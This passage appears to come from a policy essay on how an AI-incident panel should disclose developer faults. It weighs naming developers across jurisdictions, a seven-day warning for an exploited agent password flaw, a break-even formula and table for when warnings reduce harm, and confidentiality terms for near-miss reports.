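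Laws on naming developers differ between countries. If Cedar and Elm have the same kind of accident in different countries, the panel might have to name Elm but withhold Cedar's name. It could refuse reports that come with a ban on naming, but then it would know less about the countries with the most secretive laws. It would do better to accept them and state beside each total which countries didn't allow names. Readers would at least know that Elm may not be the only offender, even if it is the only developer named.

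In the case of the passwords, Cedar has already had months, so it can no longer claim a 90-day wait. Project Zero's seven-day rule for flaws that attackers are already using is a better model. The warning should name the product and tell customers how to protect themselves, without explaining how the trick works.

The most serious objection to publishing is that even a vague warning may attract attackers. Whether the warning does more good than harm depends on how many customers act on it. If it multiplies attacks by *m* and a share *s* of customers protect themselves, the harm is *m*(1 − *s*) times what it would have been without the warning. The warning therefore reduces harm if *s* is greater than 1 − 1/*m*.

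| The warning makes attacks | Share of customers who must protect themselves |
|---|---|
| 25% more common | More than 20% |
| Twice as common | More than 50% |
| Four times as common | More than 75% |

If customers can switch off the agent's access to passwords in a minute, many will, so the panel should publish. If they can do nothing until Cedar releases a fix, a public warning mostly helps attackers. The panel should then tell regulators and large customers privately, and publish as soon as there is a fix or another way for customers to protect themselves.

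Seven days is also a short time to be sure of a finding. If the panel is wrong, Cedar could lose customers over a danger that didn't exist. The three members should have to reproduce the attack before the seven days begin, and should publish any correction as prominently as the warning.

The hardest case falls under two rules. Suppose Cedar volunteers a near miss and then leaves the fault in a product people are using. If the panel warns users, other developers may not report their near misses, but if it doesn't, people may get hurt by a fault it knew about. Aviation handles this by telling pilots beforehand which reports lose their protection. The panel could similarly agree to keep Cedar's name secret only if Cedar fixes the fault within 90 days, or seven if it is already harming people. Some developers would refuse to report on those terms. They would tend to be the ones that didn't expect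 to fix the fault in time, whose reports the panel would most want.
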